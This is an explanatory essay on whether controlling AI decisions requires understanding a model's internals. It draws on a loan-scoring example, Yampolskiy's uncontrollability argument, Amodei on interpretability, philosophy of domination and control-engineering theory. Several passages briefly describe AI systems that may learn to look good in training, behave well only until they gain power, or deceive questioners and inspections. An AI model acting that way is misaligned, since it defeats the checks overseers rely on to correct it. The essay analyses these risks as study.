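# Verifying AI decisions: does control require understanding how the system works inside?

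## What there is to verify in an AI decision

An AI decision is an output of a trained model that someone acts on, for example by declining a loan or releasing a change to a software product. Verifying the decision means finding evidence that acting on the output was justified. People can compare earlier outputs with what happened afterwards, try to predict what the system will do, ask for the reasons behind an output, or check whether anyone can change or stop the system.

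They disagree about how much of this amounts to control, the power to direct, correct and stop what a system does. On one well-known view, control requires that people can explain and predict the system's decisions as well as point to good results. People who can point only to good results have mere satisfaction with outcomes, meaning that the results so far are what they want, whoever or whatever caused them. Before weighing that view, it helps to know what kind of system produces the decisions and what can be examined inside it.

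### Numbers that nobody wrote

In ordinary software, a person wrote the rule. As Dario Amodei notes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a video-game character speaks a line, or a delivery app offers the option of a tip, because a programmer put it there. Likewise, if a conventional lending program refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income, its code contains that comparison, and an auditor can find it, challenge it and have it deleted.

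A trained model comes about differently. David Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sketches the process with a simple formula:

y = f(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)

The x's are facts about a case, y is the output, and the a's are blanks, which engineers call weights. The programmer chooses the form of the formula, and training fills in the blanks. In the usual procedure for neural networks, a computer runs the formula on past cases with recorded outcomes, measures the error, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a very large number of times. In Broniatowski's sketch, training sets the weights to numbers like 5 and 9, which nobody chose.

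When a model is a single formula with a handful of facts as inputs, a person can still read it, since a large weight in front of "income" means that income counts for a lot. A neural network combines a great many such formulas in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. A weight deep in the network therefore multiplies a mixture of earlier outputs rather than a fact about the case, and a person learns almost nothing from reading it on its own. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the inside of today's text-producing models as "vast matrices of billions of numbers". A lending model would be far smaller, but networks become hard to read well below that size. He compares making these systems to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but don't design the exact structure that results.

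People choose the training data, the quantity the model should estimate, the structure of the network and when to stop training. But no programmer writes the rule that connects a given input to a given output.

### One refused loan

A hypothetical applicant asks for a loan from a lender that uses a neural network. (Many lenders use simpler scoring formulas, which make some of what follows easier.) The lender converts the application form and credit record into a row of numbers for income, existing debts, months in the current job and missed payments. This row is the input. The network multiplies and adds numbers through its layers, and these computations, together with the weights, are its internal workings. The output is a single number, which the lender reads as the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The lender then applies an ordinary written rule to refuse anyone above a certain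 risk, and sends the applicant a letter with the decision.

So the decision combines a learned score with a cut-off that someone at the lender chose and could change the same day. The model learned in training how to get from the application form to the score, and nobody chose those steps.

A regulator or the lender's own staff can begin checking a decision without looking inside the model. In black-box testing, they choose the inputs and judge the system only by its outputs. Here, they would submit made-up applications and compare the scores. This takes few resources and doesn't require confidential information. Amodei thinks it is a poor way to look for deceit in particular, because a deceptive system's outward behaviour can't be taken at face value. He compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. That concern applies much more to general-purpose systems than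 to a loan scorer.

White-box access is the ability to read and alter a model's internal workings, but it does not guarantee understanding them. The lender's engineers may be able to print every weight in the network and still have no idea what the weights do together. Interpretability is the research that tries to provide this understanding by describing a model's internal workings in terms that people can understand and test.

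A prediction is a statement about what the system will do, or whether it will be right, made before it runs. It can be about the output, such as "the system will reject this loan application", or about the output's quality, such as "ninety-five of the next hundred borrowers it approves will repay". Someone could make the second prediction with confidence from past records while knowing nothing about the network.

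An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output. Broniatowski distinguishes it from an interpretation, which tells a person what the output means for their purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. A refused applicant may care mostly about the interpretation, such as whether it is worth applying again and what to change first, whereas an engineer looking for a fault needs the explanation. Despite its name, interpretability research studies mechanisms, so it deals in what Broniatowski calls explanations.

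An explanation can sound reasonable and still be false. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the output. A loan refusal letter might give "income too low" as the reason, and most readers would accept it, even if the score would have been the same at twice the income and was actually lowered by a short time in the current job. The American credit rule Regulation B, as Broniatowski quoted it in 2021, requires a creditor to give the principal reasons for a refusal and to describe accurately "the factors actually considered or scored". A reason that is merely plausible does not meet this requirement. Amodei says that requirements of this kind are a legal barrier to using opaque models in mortgage assessment.

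The way to catch the false letter is through an intervention, a deliberate change to the input, the internal workings or the training, made to see or alter what the system does. Resubmitting the application with a higher income and nothing else changed is an intervention on the input, and it requires no access to the inside. Retraining the network without any employment data would be an intervention on the training. Amodei describes an internal intervention at Anthropic, where researchers had located a feature, a combination of activity inside the model that corresponds to a recognisable concept, for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

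### Four questions that run together

Somebody who asks whether a lending model "works" may have any of these in mind:

- Was this decision correct?
- Is the system usually correct?
- Why did it decide so?
- Can anyone change what it does next?

An answer to one of them settles little about the others. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 15%, and its model puts a hundred applicants at 20%. Suppose too that the estimate is accurate for the group, so that twenty would default if all hundred got their loans. The lender has then refused eighty people who would have repaid. Each of the eighty can say that the decision in their own case was a mistake. The lender can answer that the estimate was accurate and that nobody could have told the eighty from the twenty. Both are right, and more evidence of the system's general accuracy would not resolve the disagreement.

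Accuracy also does not reveal the reason for a decision. Broniatowski's report reproduces a well-known case from image recognition, in which a program labelled a photograph of a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the background. Such a program would do well on test photographs in which only the wolves stand in snow, but it would mislabel huskies photographed in snow. One can also know exactly how a program reached its answer and still think the answer bad. Broniatowski imagines software that sorts job applicants' résumés by merit. An engineer explaining why it rated one candidate "not eligible" would describe the mechanism, and might report that the candidate's qualifications fell short of those of certain reference candidates in the training data. Whether the sorting is any good depends on what the employer needs it for, and software that sorts by age or race does not meet that need,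 however clearly an engineer can describe how it works.

The power to change things is also separate. A branch manager can overrule the network without knowing why it refused a loan. An applicant with a complete and faithful explanation may be unable to change anything, and so may the lender, if it rents the model from another company and cannot retrain it. Recital 71 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, part of the preamble to the law, mentions a right both to obtain an explanation of an automated decision and "to challenge the decision", and a person could easily have one without the other. "Change" can mean reversing a single refusal, moving the cut-off, retraining the network or switching it off.

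### Correct by what measure?

Two of the four questions contain the word "correct", so answering them requires a standard of correctness. The easiest standard to use is a known answer. If someone already knows whether a photograph shows a husky, or what a column of figures adds up to, they can immediately mark the output right or wrong. Much testing of AI systems relies on questions of this kind because they are easy to mark.

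When a lender decides on a loan application, no one yet knows the right answer. If the loan is approved, the borrower will later repay or default, which is a fair but slow test of the decision. A refusal can't be tested this way, because the applicant never had the chance to repay. The lender's records can therefore fill up with evidence about its approvals but contain none about its refusals, including our applicant's.

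A decision can also be checked against rules. A reviewer can quickly check whether the lender applied its own cut-off. But the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the score drew on something the law forbids lenders to consider without finding out what went into it, and in that case judging whether the decision was correct requires understanding why the system made it.

Last, a decision can be checked against the wishes of the people affected, who rarely want the same thing. A loan applicant wants the money, the lender wants to be repaid at a profit, and a regulator may care most that comparable people get comparable treatment. A refusal can follow the lender's rule but disappoint an applicant who would have repaid, although no one can confirm this once the loan is refused. Anyone who reports that an AI system is "95% correct" has picked one of these measures, often without saying which.

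### Why the questions press at the end of 2026

All this would matter less if a person reviewed each decision before it took effect, but in consumer lending, at least at some firms, that has largely stopped. Upstart (2026), an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for more than a hundred banks and credit unions, reported 574,089 loans for the three months to the end of September, and says that over 90% of its loans are "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart". This is the company's own description to investors. It leaves open what the banks do, and it covers only loans made, not refusals.

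The other recent numbers come mostly from AI companies and concern agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks of many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The rates vary widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Better agents may not explain all of the rise, since OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) notes. Even if the 46% figure is accurate, agents fail to complete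 more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Some failures are obvious, such as a program crashing, but somebody has to check for the rest. According to Infobae, some of OpenAI's researchers complained of low-quality output that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

People may not have time to check what AI agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents that employees ran directly worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales mientras crece el…* explains that the study assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of every agent and sub-agent, even when several ran at once, so the ratio does not show that agents did six times as much work or produced six times as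 much value. Another finding is more directly relevant to verification. Non-technical staff would need about half the working week just to read everything their agents produce.

These agents do not run unattended, though. ‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’ (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an account of the same study, reports that 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Anthropic's model Claude was spent waiting for a person's input. But that figure does not separate waiting for someone to check the last result from waiting for the next instruction. Reassuringly, the study also found that code by agents did no worse than code by people on several signs of later trouble, such as whether someone had to correct or delete it afterwards, a result Diario TI also reports. These signs measure correctness by later events, and the study acknowledges that they miss part of what makes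 code good.

Outside the AI companies, some firms have begun to hesitate over removing human review. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls from…* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% either let certain changes to their live systems through after automated tests alone, with no human review, or were building towards that within a year, down from 75% in July. The steep drop may partly reflect who answered, and the figure combines firms that already do this with firms that only plan to. Still, more than half of those surveyed had accepted, at least as a plan, that one program's test of another program's work would be the only check on some changes before they took effect.

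## The argument that control requires explanation and prediction

The best-known argument that good results do not put anyone in control comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. By that argument, a firm that lets automated tests approve changes written by AI agents could get good results for a year without being in control. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he told the host, Lucas Perry, that to have meaningful control "you have to understand the situation", which for him means knowing what is happening, why, and what is likely to happen next.

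### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. To be in control of a system, people must understand what it is doing and why, and must know what it is likely to do next.
2. People cannot understand why a sufficiently advanced AI decides as it does.
3. People cannot predict what a sufficiently advanced AI will decide.
4. So people are not in control of a sufficiently advanced AI.
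5. None of this mentions whether the decisions are good, so good results do not change the conclusion.

"Sufficiently advanced" means much more intelligent than people. Yampolskiy supports premise 2 by arguing that an explanation short enough to follow leaves out most of what went into the decision, while a complete one would be more than a person could understand. Premise 3 rests on a separate proof about unpredictability. Premises 2 and 3 are both open to dispute, but the argument depends most on premise 1, because without it a system could be opaque and unpredictable and still be under control.

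Yampolskiy describes people who have lost control as unable to foresee what the system will do, unable to understand what it is already doing, and having "no way of influencing future decisions". Premise 1 leaves out the third condition. People who meet all three clearly aren't in control, but the disputed case is someone who can influence a system without understanding it, like the branch manager who doesn't know why the network refused a loan but can overrule it. Premise 1 implies that the manager isn't in control either, and Yampolskiy's description is no evidence for that, because the people he describes have no influence.

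Later in the Future of Life Institute interview, he uses a different test, under which humanity is in control if it can undo any change. People can often undo things they don't understand. An office can restore yesterday's copy of a database without knowing what corrupted today's, although it has to notice the corruption, and the damage has to be something a backup can repair, unlike a leaked secret. This test is also demanding, because it requires detection and reversibility, but someone could meet it without an explanation.

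### A well-cared-for child

Perry's best objection was that an adult who explains a decision to a small child always leaves most of it out, yet in good cases the adult is looking after the child's wellbeing, and the child can ask for things. He asked why people couldn't be in the same position with an AI. Yampolskiy accepted the comparison. He said people could put a much smarter system in charge of their lives, as an ideal advisor, and it might decide well for them, "but you just surrendered control to this other agent."

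The reply distinguishes being satisfied with outcomes from controlling them. The child is satisfied because it is warm, safe and fed, but it has no control because it could neither have arranged nor prevented any of this. Control can also occur without satisfaction, as when a learner driver steers into a ditch. The learner was more or less directing the car but is not at all satisfied with the result.

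As a distinction this seems right. As support for premise 1 the example is weaker than it looks, because the child lacks two things at once: it doesn't understand the adults, and it can't overrule them. Pull these apart and the power to overrule seems to matter more. A clever twelve-year-old may understand perfectly why bedtime is at nine, and predict to the minute when the light will go out, and she still has no control over bedtime. Her grandfather may understand nothing about the drugs his doctor proposes, but he can refuse them, ask for another doctor, or stop taking them on Thursday. He has some control over his treatment. (How well he uses it is another matter, since a patient who understands nothing may refuse the wrong drug.)

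Yampolskiy allows that, for any single gap in people's knowledge, someone might reasonably say that it doesn't matter so long as the outcomes are good. He worries that these gaps accumulate and leave people at the mercy of the system in every respect. He also doubts that an ideal advisor could satisfy everyone, because eight billion people want different things.

### Telling a car to stop

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, names four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

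| Kind of control | What the car does | Who settles where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway | The passenger, through the literal words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder | The car, within the passenger's order |
| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, on the assumption that the passenger needs a toilet | The car, from its model of what the passenger wants |
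| Delegated | Stops at a gym without any order, because the passenger could do with a workout | The car |

On his account, gaining control along this scale means losing safety. The explicit car follows its passenger's orders, which may get the passenger killed. The delegated car may look after the passenger very well, but the car is in control. The two in between trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither, so humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

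He also offers a paradox against explicit control. A system ordered to "Disobey!" can obey only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order said. This shows that no system can carry out every order a person could give, which rules out complete explicit control. But the paradox hardly affects ordinary control, such as a driver telling a car to "stop" or "turn left".

The car example better shows where understanding comes in. A passenger with explicit control doesn't need to know how the software works, only that saying "stop" makes the car stop. That knowledge is a prediction. Someone who said "stop" without knowing whether the car would brake or speed up would hardly be directing it. So premise 1 is partly right to require prediction, at least for control by giving orders. A thermostat doesn't need to predict, because it can correct the temperature afterwards. The same reasoning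 doesn't show that control requires an explanation.

Prediction also gets harder further down the table. Under aligned control, the passenger has to predict how the car will interpret them. Under delegated control, they would have to predict the car's judgement of what is good for them, which is supposed to be better than their own. If they could do that reliably, they would hardly need the car's advice.

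### A definition or a claim about the world

Some of Yampolskiy's wording makes premise 1 sound like a definition. If "being in control" means understanding and foreseeing what a system does as well as steering it, nobody can refute the premise, and it follows that nobody controls an opaque system. But the conclusion then only restates the definition. A lender that can overrule its network, retrain it and switch it off would lack "control" in this sense, but the argument would not show that it lacks anything besides understanding and foresight.

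If control is the power to direct, correct and stop what a system does, premise 1 becomes an empirical claim that people who don't understand a system will sooner or later fail to direct, correct or stop it. Some cases seem to count against this. In a footnote to his essay on interpretability, Amodei mentions systems, such as economies, that people understand "(and sometimes control) at the level of principles but not in detail". A central bank that raises interest rates can't say which shops will hold their prices next month, or why, but it often lowers inflation anyway. It doesn't always succeed, and it relies on a good deal of economic theory. The example suggests that control doesn't require detailed understanding, but it doesn't show that control is possible without any understanding.

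Yampolskiy now talks more in this second way. On 1 September 2026, in an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification, he said that people don't understand how neural networks arrive at decisions, and would need to understand this "to have some sort of guarantees about what's going to happen". On this view, understanding is a means to a guarantee, which raises the questions of how strong a guarantee people need and whether anything other than understanding could provide it.

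### How much understanding?

Yampolskiy often treats the requirement as a matter of degree. In 2021 he said that a gap of five IQ points between person and machine would be no big deal, and that the problems grow with the gap. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the journal version of his 2020 paper, keeps the remark that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe", because people can check its code. His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) observes that people can usually predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between, much as they can predict a physical process without following each atom. A lender makes this kind of prediction when it forecasts how many of its next hundred borrowers will repay.

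Premises 2 and 3 therefore describe one end of a scale, which Yampolskiy chooses deliberately. He analyses a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that anyone who could control that could also control any easier system. This is a sensible way to look for a proof of safety. But if such a superintelligence can't be controlled, it doesn't follow that a loan scorer, or the agents that companies use in 2026, can't be controlled.

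Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* explicitly states the all-or-nothing version. It defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. The definition doesn't include explanation. Haider argues, largely from theorems of logic and computer science, that nobody can have such control over a superintelligence. But nobody has it over a bicycle either, since a tyre may burst, so lacking complete control can't be alarming in itself. She makes the fairly mild recommendation that people stop chasing perfection, accept a small error rate, and use their time and computing power to detect departures from expected behaviour. Yampolskiy starts from nearly the same impossibility claim but refuses to accept even a small error rate, because of the harm he thinks a single error could do.

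### A million errors a minute

Perry put the milder view to him in the Future of Life Institute interview. Granted that nobody can be 100% certain what a system will do, couldn't a very high degree of certainty be enough? Yampolskiy answered with arithmetic. Suppose a system decides correctly 99.9% of the time (the published transcript has "999 effective", which presumably means this) and makes a billion decisions a minute. One decision in a thousand is wrong, which gives

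1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000

errors a minute, so a failure on the first day is certain. In ordinary software he can live with that, because someone loses a credit card number and gets a new one. He can't where the price of a rare failure is all of humanity.

The sum is right, but it counts errors, and his conclusion is about catastrophes. Getting from one to the other takes two more numbers. Call c the share of errors that would be catastrophic if nobody intervened, and r the share of those that somebody catches and reverses in time. With N decisions a minute and an error rate of e, the expected number of catastrophes a minute is

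N × e × c × (1 − r)

Nobody knows c for any real system. If it is one in a billion and no errors are caught, a catastrophe happens every thousand minutes, or roughly every seventeen hours. Yampolskiy's reply therefore keeps much of its force even on assumptions that look generous. If people or other programs catch 999 in every thousand errors, the interval grows to a million minutes, a little under two years. That is still too often, but the difference shows how much depends on catching errors.

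The formula has no term for understanding. A system that was 99.9% accurate would still make a million errors a minute even if it faithfully explained every decision. Understanding improves control only if it lowers the error rate or helps people catch errors in time. It may well do both, but the arithmetic doesn't show that it does, or that nothing else could.

The same error rate produces far fewer errors at the volumes of ordinary business. If 99.9% of the 574,089 loans that Upstart reported for its last quarter were correct, by whatever measure, about 574 were wrong, or six a day. A lender could easily review six loans a day by hand if it knew which ones were wrong. And if most of the 574 had a common cause, such as the way the network handles people who have just changed jobs, an engineer who found that cause could fix those errors together. This seems a stronger argument for understanding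 the system than the example of a billion decisions a minute.

### Ruling things out

In April 2025 Amodei drew a weaker conclusion from the same ignorance. Because people can't see the mechanisms inside a model, he wrote, they can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviours that its makers never intended, and so they "struggle to rule them out". His claim is that people lack grounds for confidence, not that they have lost control, and researchers can reduce this problem gradually. He wrote that progress in interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance lets people diagnose more of a model's faults.

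In Amodei's view, opacity also hinders people who worry about AI risk. If a model tended to deceive, they could not observe its deceptive reasoning directly, so they have to rely on theoretical arguments, which some readers find compelling and others laughable. Yampolskiy considers ignorance itself a loss of control, while Amodei argues that it keeps everyone from finding out how much danger there is.

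Amodei gives one reason for looking inside a model that doesn't depend on how control is defined. Training rewards a model for behaviour its trainers can see, so good behaviour may show only that the model has learned to look good. Inspecting its internal workings provides an independent check if the inspection played no part in training. Amodei warns engineers against training the model to pass the inspection, because the check would then no longer be independent. This is a better case for understanding than premise 1, because the model's results can't provide such a check.

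"Every advance helps" is a bit too optimistic, though. By his own account, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model but suspected that even a small model contains a billion or more. Identifying perhaps 3% of the features is useful, but if the dangerous ones are among the other 97%, it will reassure people without protecting them. His view also suits the head of an AI company, since it allows companies to keep building while understanding catches up. He does set a limit, calling it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work.

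Better tools for interpreting neural networks would make Amodei more confident in the systems they were used on. But they would do little to change Yampolskiy's view of superintelligence, because he thinks people couldn't understand a full explanation of it even if somebody wrote one.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has the most developed answer to why anyone should mind not being in control if the results are good and will stay good. He worked it out for masters, husbands and governments. He told the magazine Persuasion that, for the Romans, having a master was what made a person unfree, and that they illustrated this with a slave whose master is kindly and gentle. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that the slave is unfree however much latitude the master allows, because the law does not protect that latitude against the master's wishes.

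Pettit calls this domination. In his 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Someone who holds such power dominates others even if they never use it. Other philosophers dispute how much this idea can justify. Niko Kolodny, for example, has challenged its role in deciding what the state ought to do for its citizens.

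Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the definition to a superintelligence that wishes people well. People would live by its permission, like the pets of a kind owner. In his view, a guarantee that the system will never want to harm them doesn't solve this, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. People subject to power are free only if they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, remove it.

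Pettit's account supports half of Yampolskiy's position, that losing control is a loss even when good results are secure. It doesn't support the idea that control requires understanding, because it holds that what people need is the power to contest decisions. A slave who has studied his master for years may predict every mood and explain every order, but he is still a slave. A citizen who can take the tax office to court and vote out the government behind it is much freer, even if he finds the office baffling.

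Explanation comes back in here, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing its grounds. Sparrow says that a government must justify its power in terms that citizens accept. The loan applicant whose letter wrongly blamed her income will gather her payslips, prove her income and still not get the loan. She needs the true grounds of the decision, in terms she can dispute. A diagram of the network would be no use to her. (If anyone dominates her, it is the lender, which could use an opaque score or a moody clerk to the same effect.)

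Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also oblige people to hope that there is no perfectly good God, because such a God would hold unchecked power over them too. Luck then imagines that humanity, grown decadent and fearful, decides to strike first at any alien civilisation that has a superintelligent AI or is close to having one, and that humanity's own friendly AI stops the plan. That AI dominates humanity, yet this future is plainly better than one in which the attack goes ahead. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more. Luck concludes that people should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nothing could stop them for the right reasons.

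That may be true, but it only helps if the AI is the right kind of agent, and Luck isn't confident that it would be. People would have to establish that it was before handing over power, while they could still refuse. A record of good results wouldn't be enough to show this, because an agent that was behaving well only until it had power would have the same record. Anyone who hopes to be well governed by a machine therefore needs to know more about it than someone who keeps the power to switch it off.

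### Meaningful human control

Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons ask what makes human control over a machine "meaningful" when nobody is steering it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant people's reasons for and against what it does, so that it would act differently if those reasons changed. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others can rightly hold that person responsible.

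Tracking requires more than good results. If a faulty sensor makes a car pull over just as its passenger begins to feel ill, the car has done the right thing, but it wasn't responding to the illness, so it wasn't tracking reasons. To find out whether a system tracks reasons, someone has to vary the reasons and see how its behavior changes, which black-box testing can do at least in part. Tracing does require a modest understanding of the system, but nobody has to know what the weights do. Somebody at the lender should know, for instance, that the score is unreliable for recent immigrants, and should accept that wrongful refusals are the lender's fault.

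By these conditions, a person can control a system without giving it orders, which Yampolskiy's scale of four kinds of control doesn't allow for. Even his delegated car might meet them, if it drove to the gym because the passenger had good reason to go, would have driven home if the passenger had been tired, and had a maker who understood how it tends to behave. Many passengers would still object that they hadn't asked to go. The car can respond to a passenger's reasons without letting the passenger decide, and Pettit would say that this makes it the passenger's master, even if a considerate one.

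### Other people's brains

People can supervise one another without an account of each other's internal workings, so control does not require one. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician, make a version of this argument in an article for Warwick Business School. A brain has around 100 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections, and no one can inspect them, including the brain's owner. Instead, people ask for reasons, ask what someone would do if things were different, check today's answer against yesterday's, and build trust over repeated dealings. Chater and Myers propose treating AI systems in much the same way.

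John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics apply a double standard when they ask algorithms for a kind of transparency that no judge or official has ever supplied. People explain their decisions by citing their beliefs and goals, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of that sort should generally be enough from machines too.

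The objection seriously weakens premise 1 if understanding means knowing the mechanism, but it does less to weaken the premise as Yampolskiy states it. A manager who supervises a clerk understands, in everyday terms, what the clerk is doing and why, and can usually guess what the clerk will do next, without knowing any neuroscience. The comparison therefore shows that explanations can be useful at a much higher level than neurons or weights, but it leaves open whether an AI system's stated reasons are any good.

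Chater and Myers acknowledge that people share a kind of mind, a body and an evolutionary history, which gives them some basis for guessing what lies behind another person's words. A language model's justification may sound right but have no reliable connection with the computation that produced its answer. People also sincerely invent reasons after the fact, so Chater and Myers rely on cross-examination rather than on the justifications themselves. But they concede that a capable system could pass every such check and still be unreliable, or be actively deceiving its questioner, and that studying internal mechanisms still matters a great deal for safety.

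Another difference is that a prejudiced loan officer does harm in one branch, whereas a lender may run the same network in every branch, repeating the same mistake. Asking more of a network than of a person may be a double standard, but the higher standard is easier to meet for a network because, unlike a brain, its owner can inspect and experiment on it without surgery.

In the interview with The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy replies that nobody ever made people safe either. Employees steal data and spouses cheat, despite morals, laws and lie detectors. He argues that societies cope because everyone has about the same power and intelligence, so a group can restrain any one person, and that this will fail against something a million times smarter. The reply is serious, but it shifts the argument from understanding to power. If people have been kept in check by rough equality of power rather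 than by being understood, the trouble with a superintelligence is that nobody could restrain it.

His practical advice has hardened since 2021, when he said only that people should act very differently if the control problem had no solution. By September 2026 he wanted a permanent ban on general superintelligence and thought a pause would not be enough. He compares a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to run forever without a single mistake, however capable it became and whoever attacked it. He says existing safeguards make systems safer, though not safe, and give people more time.

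Yampolskiy would keep narrow tools, and suggests training an advanced model only to fold proteins. He thinks engineers can test a program that schedules flights because they know in advance what a mistake looks like, such as a flight that leaves after the date the traveller has to arrive. They don't know what a mistake would look like in a system that invents new physics. Yet a neural network that folds proteins also consists of numbers that nobody wrote, and Amodei remarks that the patterns AI finds in protein data are often hard for people to understand and give them no biological insight. Yampolskiy still accepts such a system because it has one job and a person decides what to do with the answer.

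## How much a controller has to know

Even on Yampolskiy's view, people can have some control over a system they don't understand. Control engineers, who design things like autopilots and heating systems, have spent decades studying how much a controller needs to know, and they have exact definitions. Writers on AI mostly lack them. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the AI control problem before writing his own, which asks how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence but leaves "control" undefined. Chong, whom he quotes, told fellow control engineers that the problem apparently arises from "the lack of controllability of machines", and that in principle it isn't very different from the problems in their textbooks.

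### Gauges and levers

An engineer describes a system by its state, a list of numbers that, together with later inputs, determines what happens next. For the simplest kind of system, called linear, the description looks like this:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t)

Here x is the state, u is what the controller does, y is what the gauges show, and A, B and C are tables of fixed numbers. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined two properties of such systems. A system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps. It is observable if the inputs and gauge readings over a finite number of steps are enough to work out its starting state.

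Neither definition involves reasons. Controllability is about what the inputs could achieve, whether or not anyone knows which inputs to use, and observability is about what a person who already has A, B and C could work out from the outside.

A small example fails on both counts:

x1(t+1) = 0.5·x1(t) + u(t)

x2(t+1) = 1.1·x2(t)

The only gauge measures x1, but the harm comes from x2. For example, x1 could be the number of failing tests in a company's software and x2 the number of copies of a security flaw, both in thousands. No test checks for the flaw, and AI agents reproduce it whenever they imitate older code. Each day, the number of failing tests halves and the number of copies of the flaw grows by a tenth.

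Kalman's test for controllability counts the independent directions among B and A·B, a number called the rank. A system with two numbers in its state needs a rank of two to pass. Here B is (1, 0) and A·B is (0.5, 0). Both have a zero in second place, so the rank is one, and no series of inputs can move x2. The test for observability does the same with C, (1, 0), and C·A, (0.5, 0). The rank is again one, so no series of readings can reveal x2.

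Suppose x1 starts at 1, x2 starts at 0.001, and nobody intervenes. After ten days about one failing test is left, and soon there are none. After a hundred days x2 has reached 0.001 × 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13.8, which is nearly 14,000 copies of the flaw. The gauge readings are exactly the same as they would have been without the flaw, so a manager who relies on them would be right about the tests but couldn't detect the flaw.

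Adding a gauge for x2 makes the system observable, and two readings are enough to show that x2 grows by a tenth each day. The manager can explain where the copies come from and predict that x2 will pass 1 on day 73. It does, because the input still doesn't reach x2. This manager meets both of Yampolskiy's requirements, explanation and prediction, but has no control over the flaw.

A manager who can remove copies of the flaw but can't count them isn't much better off. If the manager makes one correction that leaves an error of 0.0001, the error grows to about 1.4 in a hundred days. A manager who can both count and remove copies can solve the problem easily by removing six-tenths of them each day, so that x2 halves daily. This requires counting the copies, but it doesn't require a theory of why agents imitate bad code.

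It is sometimes possible to work out x2 without looking inside the system. Suppose the single gauge read the sum x1 + x2. The first two readings would be 1.001 and 0.5011. Without the flaw, the second reading would be half the first, or 0.5005. Dividing the extra 0.0006 by the difference between the two growth factors (1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6) gives x2 = 0.001. So black-box testing can reveal a hidden quantity if it affects the output. But this calculation requires a gauge accurate to four decimal places and a person who already knows the growth factors, and nobody knows the equivalent numbers for a large neural network.

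Failing Kalman's tests is not always a problem, either. If x2 shrank by a tenth each day instead of growing, the system would still fail both tests, but the flaw would die out without anyone seeing it. Most people don't need complete control, but they do need some grounds for thinking that whatever they can't see or reach will stay small.

### Steering with an unknown number

In the opposite case the controller knows very little and succeeds anyway. Take a shower in an unfamiliar hotel, where u is how far the tap is turned, y is how much warmer the water is than cold, and

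y = k·u

The bather doesn't know k. They want the temperature r, and after each reading they adjust the tap by half of what is missing:

u(t+1) = u(t) + 0.5·(r − y(t))

This is feedback control, in which the controller acts on the gap between the target and the result. To see whether the gap closes, multiply the rule by k and subtract it from r:

r − y(t+1) = (1 − 0.5k)·(r − y(t))

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5k, and the error dies away if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which means for any k between 0 and 4. With a target of 10 and the tap closed at the start, the first error is 10:

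| k | Factor per step | Size of the error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
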